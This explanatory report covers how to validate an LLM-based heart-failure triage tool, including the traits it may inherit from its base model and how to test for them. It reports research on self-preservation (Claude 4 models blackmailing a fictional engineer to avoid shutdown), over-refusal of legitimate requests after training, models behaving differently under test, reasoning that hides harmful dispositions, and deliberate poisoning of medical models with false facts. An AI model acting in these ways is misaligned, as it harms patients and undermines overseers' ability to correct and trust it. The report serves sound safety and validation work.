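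FDA seems open to using language models as graders. It suggested that graders should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer, and that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", as Innolitics quotes it. Limbic has already used a language model to score its real-world conversations, after checking the model's scores against the clinicians' scores from the trial. Clinicians also scored 128 of the real-world transcripts.

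The grader may share the device's faults. According to FDA's record of the 2024 meeting, FDA scientist Aldo Badano warned of leakage between models in this kind of evaluation. If the heart-failure tool wrongly accepts a salty meal as an explanation, a grader built on the same base model may make the same mistake and pass the conversation. A model from another developer is safer but not fully independent, since large developers train on much of the same public text.

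Overall agreement with clinicians is a poor check on such a grader. If 95% of the tool's conversations are fine, a grader that passes everything will agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and catch no errors. The manufacturer should instead collect conversations that clinicians have marked as wrong, including many where the patient was persuasive, and measure how many the grader catches.

### "Competency" and the missing specification

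The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous evaluation but objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It recommends instead evaluating devices on specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and recording where a device works reliably and where it does not.

The objection is stronger than it may look, because nobody has long experience of how well a new base model's test scores predict the rest of its work. Examiners do have that experience with doctors, so a medical exam can test only a sample of a doctor's knowledge. A new base model may handle rare drug interactions well and then accept a patient's story about her dinner without question. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since under FDA's proposal manufacturers would choose tests for each device's intended use. But marketing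 departments would like to claim that a device is "competent in heart-failure triage," and a list of tested tasks would be more accurate.

Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially verification and validation under new names, and doubts that the new names will help. Her more important criticism is that FDA discussed acceptance criteria without explaining how to write design inputs for a device whose output varies. Design inputs are the written requirements from which a manufacturer derives its acceptance criteria.

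The heart-failure tool shows why this has to come first. Suppose one patient blames her two extra kilos on a salty meal and another says she weighed herself in winter boots. If the requirement is only to "give appropriate advice", a grader cannot tell whether the tool may accept either explanation. The manufacturer could instead require the tool to advise a call after any two-kilo gain, unless the patient weighs herself again without the boots and the gain disappears. A grader could then determine the right answer in both conversations and in any variation on them.

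### A plan for the heart-failure tool

The plan below is for the open-text version with the override rule. The numbers are illustrative, as FDA has set none.

| Step | What the manufacturer does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Heart-failure clinicians write down the right advice for each type of case, including which explanations the tool may accept | Three other clinicians apply the rules to 50 cases and agree on at least 48 |
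| 2. Separate parts | Runs 1,000 past patient messages through the model, and tests the filter and override rule | The model records at least 98% of weights and symptoms correctly |
| 3. Simulated patients | Runs 400 new, private cases ten times each, with and without the override rule | With the rule on, at least 98% of patients who need a call or hospital get that advice, including those who explain symptoms away |
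| 4. Actors | Thirty older adults each play ten cases on their own phones | The tool misses no emergency and sends no more than 5% of stable patients to hospital |
| 5. Real patients | Follows 300 patients for eight weeks, with a nurse checking all advice the same day | The tool agrees with a clinician panel at least as often as a typical nurse does |

The manufacturer should show the plan to FDA and the notified body before step 3, because changing the pass marks later would look like fitting them to the results. It should also write down in advance which changes would require it to return to an earlier step. A new base model would mean repeating at least steps 2 to 4.

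Step 5 would produce up to 16,800 daily conversations (300 × 56), but most would be with patients whose weight had barely changed. Suppose 300 conversations involve a two-kilo gain, and in 60 of those the patient explains it away. If the tool gives wrong advice in three of the 60, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 14%.

The simulated patients in step 3 can narrow that range, since the manufacturer can create as many persuasive patients as it likes. But simulations cannot show how often real patients argue with the tool, or what they say when they do. The manufacturer could use the patients' words from step 5 to write better cases, then repeat step 3 with them before release.

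## What a clinical tool can inherit from its base model

The patient who blames her weight gain on a salty meal is invented, but researchers have measured the tendency she illustrates and several others that a clinical tool could inherit. Some studies used medical tasks. Others used computer code, strings of numbers or fictional office scenes, and their results are more useful for explaining how traits spread than for predicting what a patient would see. Most of the studies tested general models with added instructions or further training rather than finished devices, so a manufacturer still has to judge how far each result applies to its own tool.

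### Where the traits come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a foundation model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of human writing. It learns the errors and prejudices in that writing along with the facts. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites work by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated discredited claims about race and medicine.

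Later stages turn this text predictor into an assistant. Developers commonly ask people to rate the model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so this training can reward the model for agreeing with users over being accurate, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task, and concluded that it probably comes from how developers train such models rather than from a quirk of one product.

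The same article gives the example of a patient with obsessive fears who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. A skilled therapist would help him discover that the feared outcome doesn't happen. A sycophantic model may instead soothingly list improbable ways it could happen and so strengthen the fear that treatment is meant to reduce.

A model can also keep traits from pretraining because its later training didn't cover the situations where they appear. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. They attributed the behaviour mostly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats. In the blackmail test, the model instead acted on its own through software tools, and it fell back on patterns from pretraining, probably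 including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Blackmail is not a realistic concern for a heart-failure tool, but its manufacturer may well use the base model in a way that the developer's training barely covered. For example, booking an appointment through a clinic's software with no one monitoring is much less like a general assistant's usual work than discussing symptoms with a patient is.

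### Medical evidence: agreeing to an illogical request

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct medical test of agreement. It asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen are, so the advice makes no sense. The test covered 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare. The models had the knowledge to refuse, since the researchers' earlier work had shown that all five could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly.

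They then tried two additions to the prompt: a statement that the model could refuse, and an instruction to recall how the two names were related before answering. The table gives the number of refusals out of 50.

| Model | Plain request | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 3 | At least 33 |

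With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave the right reason for refusing. The smallest Llama model mostly refused without giving the right reason, which suggests that it had become more likely to refuse in general without detecting the error.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models could have very different refusal rates. Writing a letter also differs from advising a patient, since the model might treat the request as a writing exercise. The finding more likely to hold for newer models is that a model can have a fact and still not use it when a user's request assumes the opposite.

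The additions also affected some models more than others. Permission to refuse, used alone, raised refusals to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o but made little difference to the Llama models. If the heart-failure tool's instructions include the sentence "You may disagree with the patient", it could work well on one base model and do almost nothing on its replacement.

### Medical evidence: advice that follows the patient's social description

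Omar and colleagues tested a different trait in a 2025 Nature Medicine study. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing the patient's social description but none of the clinical facts. Nine models, some proprietary and some open, produced more than 1.7 million answers, about six per version from each model.

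The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, according to the same review. They were also more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

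The pattern appeared in all nine models, so the cause is more likely to be sources the developers share, such as public text from the internet, than any one company's training method. A manufacturer therefore could not count on avoiding the problem by choosing another supplier.

Other biases vary more between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, on clinical tasks. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the cases it invented for medical students. Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower. Changing the base model could therefore leave a tool still biased, but against a different group of patients.

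For the heart-failure tool, this evidence is more troubling than the drug letters, because Omar and colleagues tested decisions much like the tool's. Even if the tool were restricted to three answers, a patient's housing situation could still change its advice from "call the clinic" to "go to hospital". The manufacturer can and should leave clinically irrelevant social details out of the records it sends to the model. But the patient may mention in the chat that she slept in her car, and sometimes that detail matters clinically, for instance if she has nowhere to keep her medicines cool.

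### Medical evidence: false facts planted in a model

The previous two traits were unintended, but researchers have also put false medical information into models on purpose to see how noticeable the damage would be. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that altering 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to insert incorrect biomedical facts, a result the researchers checked with 1,025 such facts. The model then repeated the errors in its output but performed as before on other biomedical tasks.

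In a 2025 Nature Medicine paper, Alber and colleagues planted false claims in the text used to train language models. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors than models trained on clean text, yet they performed just as well on common medical benchmarks.

An attack on the weights matters most to a manufacturer that downloads its base model. Many people publish modified copies of open models, and a checksum taken after the download doesn't prove that the files were sound. The manufacturer should get the weights from the original developer and compare the checksum with one the developer publishes. Poisoned training text is harder to guard against, because even the developer may not know it is there. The clinic's protocol, which the tool retrieves for each conversation, offers some protection, but only for the drugs it covers.

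### Evidence from outside medicine: traits that arrive through further training

The manufacturer's own training can also introduce traits, even when the training examples look harmless. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

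Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 family models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later reported it in Google's Gemma 3. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the transfer generally required the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model.

Sample conversations are expensive, so a manufacturer that needs 5,000 exchanges between nurses and patients may ask a model to write most of them, and the obvious choice is the model it already pays for. The model that writes the conversations (the teacher) and the one trained on them (the student) then share a base model, the condition under which Cloud and colleagues saw traits spread. If the manufacturer told the teacher to sound warm and reassuring, a nurse could delete every conversation that wrongly reassures a patient and still not be sure of having removed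 the tendency. Using human-written conversations, or a model from another developer, should reduce this risk.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is correct, the danger is narrower than it first seemed, but it would still apply to manufacturers that use LoRA, which is popular because it is cheap. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model may not know whether it is affected. OpenAI, for example, does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

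Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure computer code, sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A manufacturer might inadvertently train its tool on old conversations in which a hurried nurse gave poor advice. The experiment suggests that this could cause harmful answers beyond the topics of those conversations.

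When training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly, the base model partly determines where the misbehaviour appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models misbehaved much more on some questions than on others. They could predict part of this pattern from the model's internal activity before the narrow training began. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that greatly reduced the harm elsewhere while teaching the narrow task equally well.

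In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by trying to improve models instead. They first trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

The same could happen to a device manufacturer that repeats its own training on a new version of the base model, because that training also comes after everything the developer has done.

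### How much a change of model can alter one trait

One trait that is easy to compare across current models is how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on a broad range of topics. It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the hallucination rate. The firm reports these figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

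| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

If patients asked the heart-failure tool 100 questions a month that neither the retrieved documents nor the model could answer, perhaps about an unusual herbal remedy, a version built on Gemini 4 Argon would invent about four answers at these rates, and one built on GPT-6.2 Astra would invent 59. The real difference could be much smaller, because the test covers far more than medicine and the manufacturer would instruct either model to say when it doesn't know. But a manufacturer that validated its tool on Gemini 4 Argon would have had little reason to test that instruction thoroughly.

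An upgrade from the same developer can also change how often a model guesses, even while the model improves in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index, but its guessing rate was 59%, up from 50%.

The two Google models show why a manufacturer needs to look at more than one number. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%. Out of 1,000 questions, Argon left 520 without a correct answer and guessed wrongly on about 21 of them (520 × 0.04), while Carbon left 420 and guessed wrongly on about 46 (420 × 0.11). Carbon gave 100 more correct answers but more than twice as many wrong ones. That is probably a good trade for a student writing an essay, but it may not be for a patient who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one and will act on either.

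### Removing a trait, hiding it or adding a new one

Further training, instructions and filters can all stop an unwanted trait from appearing in the cases a manufacturer checks. If the trait also disappears from cases that nobody prepared for, the manufacturer has removed it for practical purposes. Otherwise it is only hidden, and a patient who phrases things differently may bring it out again.

The drug-letter study is an encouraging example of removing an inherited flaw. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama model on 300 illogical drug requests, each paired with a good refusal written by a larger model. They estimated that training the Llama model cost under 10 dollars. They then tested both models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that the training had not included. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama's from 30 to 99. The models also improved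 on requests about singers, writers and places, where they had to match two names for the same thing. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

But the training also made the models refuse some legitimate requests. Given 20 reasonable requests, including some based on real FDA drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with only 12. The researchers consider this balance acceptable because the models explained their refusals. In a clinical tool, refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious fault. A heart-failure tool that had learned to distrust patients' explanations in the same way might send a woman to hospital for apparent weight gain even after she explained that she had weighed herself in winter boots.

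Kutasov and colleagues had less success when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on the problem. They generated about 10,000 training scenarios that resembled their tests and showed the AI behaving properly, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

The best training set looked quite different from the tests. It showed people asking for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI giving thoughtful answers. It achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's developer had instead trained it on scenarios resembling the tests. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues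 warn that this kind of direct training is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

These results concern fictional blackmail and sabotage, so they may not apply fully to a tool that defers to patients. Still, they suggest an easy experiment for the manufacturer. It could write one set of sample conversations in which the nurse only says "please call the clinic", and another in which she explains that salt can make the body hold fluid, so a salty meal is no reason to ignore the weight gain. If the explanation works as it did for Claude, the second set should also help with patients who blame a new medicine or a faulty scale.

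Researchers disagree somewhat about how well such training carries over. Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. Lindsey thinks that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

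Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and kept working on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods devised by 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

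The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the experiment covered faults that already had public benchmarks. Several exist for general sycophancy, but a manufacturer could not download one for deference to heart patients about their weight. The manufacturer would have to define and measure that fault before a person or a machine could train against it.

Research on models' internal workings also suggests that fine-tuning may not remove what a base model learned. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without erasing it. The paper also found that further training tends to reuse functions that the model's neurons, its basic computing units, had already acquired in pretraining. Fine-tuning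 on a manufacturer's few thousand conversations is therefore more likely to change when the model uses an existing behavior than to delete that behavior.

Instructions do not change the model itself. They can work very well, as the 47 refusals out of 50 show, but the most effective addition in that study was a reminder of the fact that the request contradicted. Chen and colleagues concede that this approach does not scale, since someone has to know in advance which fact each bad request will contradict. The heart-failure manufacturer could write "a salty meal does not explain a two-kilo gain" into its instructions, but it could not list every explanation patients will think of.

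Filters do not change the model either. A filter that checks only the reply cannot detect when a permitted answer, such as "carry on as usual", is wrong for the patient who receives it. A safeguard needs its own source of information to catch that error, as the override rule has in the connected scales.

### Whether narrow tools express these traits

Some manufacturers will reply that these findings concern general models and that such traits have little opportunity to appear in a narrow tool, and they have good evidence. Aidoc's software reads scans, so it isn't exposed to flattery or persuasion. UpDoc's dose calculation follows fixed rules. In Limbic's trial, four different base models delivered therapy of similar quality once the company had put its own layer around them. The most alarming behaviour in the general studies also came from contrived situations, in which a model discovered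 an engineer's affair and had the means to use it as leverage.

The argument is convincing for dramatic traits such as blackmail, which a heart-failure tool has no opportunity to carry out. It is weaker for ordinary traits such as agreeing with the user, which can appear whenever a patient expresses an opinion, and the tool talks to a patient every morning.

Even a low failure rate can matter in a widely used product. With the best instructions, GPT-4 still wrote three of the 50 letters, or 6%. That rate may not carry over to a heart-failure tool, but suppose such a tool failed equally often when patients explained away a real weight gain. If 1% of its 10,000 users did this each morning, about six people would get wrong advice every day.

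The useful distinction is between tools that leave a judgement to the model and tools that do not. A manufacturer can go through its design and list those judgements, then look for a trait that could distort each one. For the open-text heart-failure tool, the list might begin like this:

| Judgement left to the model | Trait that could distort it | Where researchers observed the trait |
|---|---|---|
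| Does "a bit puffed, but that's my age" count as breathlessness? | Agreement with the user | Medical: letters about drugs, older models |
| Does this patient need the clinic or the hospital? | Sensitivity to social description | Medical: emergency cases, nine models |
| Is this herbal remedy safe with her tablets? | Guessing | General: factual questions, current models |
| What should happen when the booking system returns an error? | Falling back on pretraining | General: fictional scenarios, Claude models |

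A tick box for breathlessness would eliminate the first row. However, some patients who think their breathlessness is due to age would never tick the box, though they might have mentioned the symptom in a chat.

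## Testing for inherited dispositions before release

Once a manufacturer has listed the judgements it leaves to the base model and the traits that could distort them, it still has to find out which of those traits its tool has. A clinical trial is poorly suited to this because it takes patients roughly as they come, while a disposition may appear only after a particular trigger, such as a patient mentioning a relative who works in medicine.

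### The chance that a trial catches a rare trigger

Suppose the heart-failure tool lacked its override rule, and a patient reported that she had gained two kilos but that her sister, a nurse, had told her not to worry. Suppose also that this happens in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and that half the time the base model defers to the sister and tells the patient to carry on as usual.

Let q be the share of conversations that contain the trigger, and p the chance of the behaviour once the trigger is there. A random conversation then shows the behaviour with probability pq, here 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. It fails to show it with probability 1 − pq. If the manufacturer tests n independent conversations, all of them fail to show it with probability (1 − pq)^n, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

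1 − (1 − pq)^n

| Test | n | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 patients, one conversation each | 300 | 14% |
| 1,500 patients, one conversation each | 1,500 | 53% |
| 6,000 patients, one conversation each | 6,000 | 95% |
| Conversations that all contain the trigger | 5 | 97% |

A tool that holds 100,000 conversations a year would meanwhile give this wrong advice about 50 times.

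The last row uses the same formula with q = 1, which gives 1 − 0.5^5. If the tester thinks of the sister, five conversations that could be written in an afternoon do slightly better than a trial with 6,000 patients.

Drug regulators have long accepted that trials miss rare harms. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) states that no database of patients studied before approval can be large enough to detect every safety problem. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, it generally recommends that 1,500 people take the drug, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. A device manufacturer has less excuse for leaving a suspected trigger untested, because a software tester can write the trigger into as many conversations as the budget allows, while a drug company cannot produce patients with a rare vulnerability on demand.

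### What a clean result allows

If none of the 300 patients gets wrong advice, a reasonable upper limit on the error rate is the rate r at which a test of n patients would have a 5% chance of showing no errors, so that (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, r is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 patients the limit is 1%, or up to 1,000 wrong answers in 100,000 conversations.

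*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A study in which a nurse checks all advice the same day would catch most errors, but one that relied on patients' complaints would miss many, since a patient whom the tool wrongly reassures has no reason to complain.

The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. In the validation plan's eight-week study, patients would explain away a real weight gain in perhaps 60 of up to 16,800 conversations. If the study found no errors, the limit on the error rate would be about 0.02% for all conversations but 5% for those 60. The manufacturer should report both limits.

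### Why correlated cases count for less

All of these figures assume independent cases. If the 16,800 conversations were independent, the study would almost certainly detect the deference to the nurse. But a patient who mentions a sister will probably mention her again, so the conversations are not independent. If all the conversations with the trigger come from 1 in 1,000 patients, a study of 300 patients has only a 26% chance of enrolling at least one of them (1 − 0.999^300), however many weeks it lasts.

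Written tests have the same weakness when they consist of rewordings. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, runs from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same information. With six rewordings of each question and an ICC of 0.4, the design effect is 3, so 180 replies provide about as much information as 60 independent ones.

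In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used six rewordings of each question to measure how further training changes a model's tendencies. Kaplan found that correlation between the rewordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

The five directed tests can lose their power in the same way. Suppose p is 0.5 because the model always defers to nurses and never to pharmacists. Five rewordings of a conversation about one relative would then find the problem only half the time, depending on which profession the tester picked. The tester should vary the relative, the profession and the symptom, as well as the wording.

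### Directed tests

#### Paired cases

A tester can find out whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's advice by running the same case with and without it. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes this method for emergency care. The researchers left each patient's symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged and added a single phrase saying, for example, that the patient needed an interpreter or had no insurance. A consistent change in the model's decision must come from that phrase.

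A generative tool may also change its advice at random. Suppose the manufacturer adds "I lost my job last month" to 500 cases and the advice changes in 40. If 20 patients get more urgent advice and 20 less urgent, the tool is probably inconsistent. A split of 35 to 5 would suggest that the phrase affects the advice. Running the unchanged cases twice shows how much inconsistency to expect. Kaplan did this throughout, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about three percentage points.

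A tool that told everyone to call the clinic would pass all of these tests, so the manufacturer also needs pairs in which the detail should change the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers had a model make the smallest realistic change to a case that would justify a different answer. In one example, changing a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg raised the starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

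The manufacturer can use a similar pair of prompts to test whether the heart-failure tool guesses. It asks the tool about a herbal remedy, then removes the only retrieved passage that answers the question and asks again. The tool should now reply that it doesn't have the answer, unless the underlying model can answer reliably without the passage.

#### Patients who press a wrong belief

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) pairs plain prompts with stressful versions. In one type of test, a patient insists that their diabetes is extremely well controlled, although the clinical findings contradict this. Another type checks whether the model can separate strong emotional language from the symptoms of a heart attack.

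For the heart-failure tool, the tester can raise the pressure in steps. The patient first blames the salty meal, then repeats this after the tool advises a call, then adds that her sister agrees, and finally complains that the tool always overreacts. The share of wrong advice at each step is a separate estimate of p, and together the estimates show how much pressure it takes to change the tool's advice from right to wrong.

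Some test patients, such as the woman in winter boots, should be right when they disagree with the tool. Otherwise the manufacturer could get a perfect score by building a tool that never changes its answer.

#### Long conversations

A tool may recognise breathlessness in a patient's first message and overlook it in the thirtieth. Innolitics lists long conversations and changes in the order of information among the robustness tests that FDA proposed in August. A simple test combines the two by putting the same remark at different points in the same conversation.

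Conversations can also be longer than they seem to the patient. If the tool sends the base model the past week's chats each morning, the input may already contain six replies of "carry on as usual" on a day when the patient should call. The manufacturer should include such histories in its tests.

Kaplan tried an extreme version of this by placing 100 exchanges before each question to a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each exchange contained harmful medical advice written as if the model had given it. The model gave no harmful advice in its new answers, but it left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of space. A breathless patient who gets no reply is also at risk, so the manufacturer should count missing answers as well as wrong ones.

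#### The same tests on other base models

Running the same tests on the tool with two or three base models shows which weaknesses the manufacturer could avoid by changing supplier. The comparison can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, and they may all share the social biases in emergency advice.

The manufacturer can also compare the tool before and after its own further training, to separate inherited dispositions from those the training added. Kaplan recommends training two versions at the same size and settings, one with the questionable part of the data and one without. For the heart-failure tool, the second version might replace the hurried nurse's conversations with better ones. This control matters because harmless training also changes models. A small Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone.

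Such comparisons take far fewer replies with directed tests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing an error rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. If the tests contain the trigger and the two rates are 30% and 50%, about 90 replies from each model are enough. The manufacturer should compare the results trait by trait. In Kaplan's preliminary run, a model's overall score across seven traits barely changed after harmful training, although its score for one of them fell by about 18 points.

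#### The developer's own safety report

A developer's system card can suggest triggers that the manufacturer would not think of, such as repeated objections. The manufacturer should also look for doubts about the tests themselves, which the scores alone would not reveal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Kaplan's references identify the source as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

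### Testing with reasoning on and off

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company using the model can often shorten or switch off this step. Kaplan's main experiment shows how much this setting can matter. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Each version then answered 240 new medical questions.

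| Harmful share of the training answers | Harmful answers, reasoning on | Harmful answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the grading software recognised only 77% of known harmful answers. In a related test of self-interested behaviour, a few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change at the 75% level.

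Suppose the heart-failure manufacturer validates its tool with reasoning on, then shortens the reasoning because patients dislike waiting. The validation results may no longer apply, even though the model version, instructions and filters are unchanged. The manufacturer should test the tool with reasoning on and off, even if it plans to use only one setting, because the results with reasoning off give a better idea of what the model learned in training.

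Kaplan studied two small open models, only one of which can reason, and deliberately caused the change. It is unknown whether reasoning hides such changes as well in the much larger models that most manufacturers would buy.

### When nobody knows the trigger

Without a suspected trigger, the manufacturer must use the first formula, but it can still improve its odds, for example by filling its simulated conversations with unusual details about families, jobs, diets and beliefs. If this raises the share of cases with the unknown trigger from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the manufacturer needs about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. However, it cannot know whether the share has risen, and the error rate in such an unusual sample is a poor guide to the rate among real patients.

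The manufacturer could also compare base models by running 10,000 past patient messages through versions of the tool built on two different models. If the advice differs in 150 cases, a nurse needs to read only those, and may notice that several mention a relative in medicine. This search will miss any trigger that affects both models in the same way.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a more mathematical approach. They give each message its own probability of producing the behaviour, p_i, so that the chance of at least one failure in n messages is:

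1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

If every p_i equals pq, this is the formula used above. In practice, a few messages account for most of the risk. The researchers estimated p_i for each test message, took the ten highest values, and extrapolated from them to estimate the highest p_i in a far larger set. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value.

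A tenfold error could mean 50 wrong answers a year instead of 5, but even a rough forecast is more informative than a count of zero. The method also assumes that the test messages come from the same source as later ones. If the test set contains nothing like the trigger, the forecast may miss it entirely.

### When the model behaves differently under test

The formulas also assume that the model responds to a tester as it would to a patient. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of each of six open models differed enough between real chats and benchmark questions to tell the two apart better than chance. Yet another model, used as a judge, detected no sign that the model was aware of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. A manufacturer therefore cannot rule out the problem by reading transcripts.

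A model that can tell tests from real use may still behave the same in both. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, averaging a rating of 6 out of 7, but the most test-like ones showed no less change in behaviour than the others. Kaplan also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. However, Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently once it recognised a test, so such behaviour is at least possible.

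For a trait such as deference to patients, an accidental difference between behaviour in tests and in use seems more likely than a deliberate one. A model may have learned to be careful with neat, complete, exam-like cases, but patients do not write like that. The best precaution is to test with real patient messages, including their typing errors and missing details, sent through the same software that patients will use. The manufacturer can then compare these results with those from invented conversations containing the same trigger. If the tool defers to the sister in 10% of the invented conversations and 30% of those based on real messages, the invented ones are too easy.

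The test should also match the tool's task. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose work Kaplan summarises, gave a misbehaving model more safety training on chat-style questions. It then behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. If the heart-failure tool books appointments, good results from its conversations are weak evidence of how it handles a failed booking.

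### Looking inside the model

A manufacturer that has downloaded the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. One method identifies how this activity differs between answers that show a trait and answers that do not, then measures how far later training has shifted the model in the direction of that difference. This could in principle reveal a disposition even if testers have not found the input that triggers it.

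Kaplan tested this method using published code, and the results are partly encouraging. In the version trained on 75% harmful answers, the power-seeking reading showed 71% of the shift seen after fully harmful training, while the model's answers looked normal when reasoning was on. But training on correct advice alone had also shifted this reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content then added. Repeating the training with a different random starting point also changed some readings by about a fifth of their full range.

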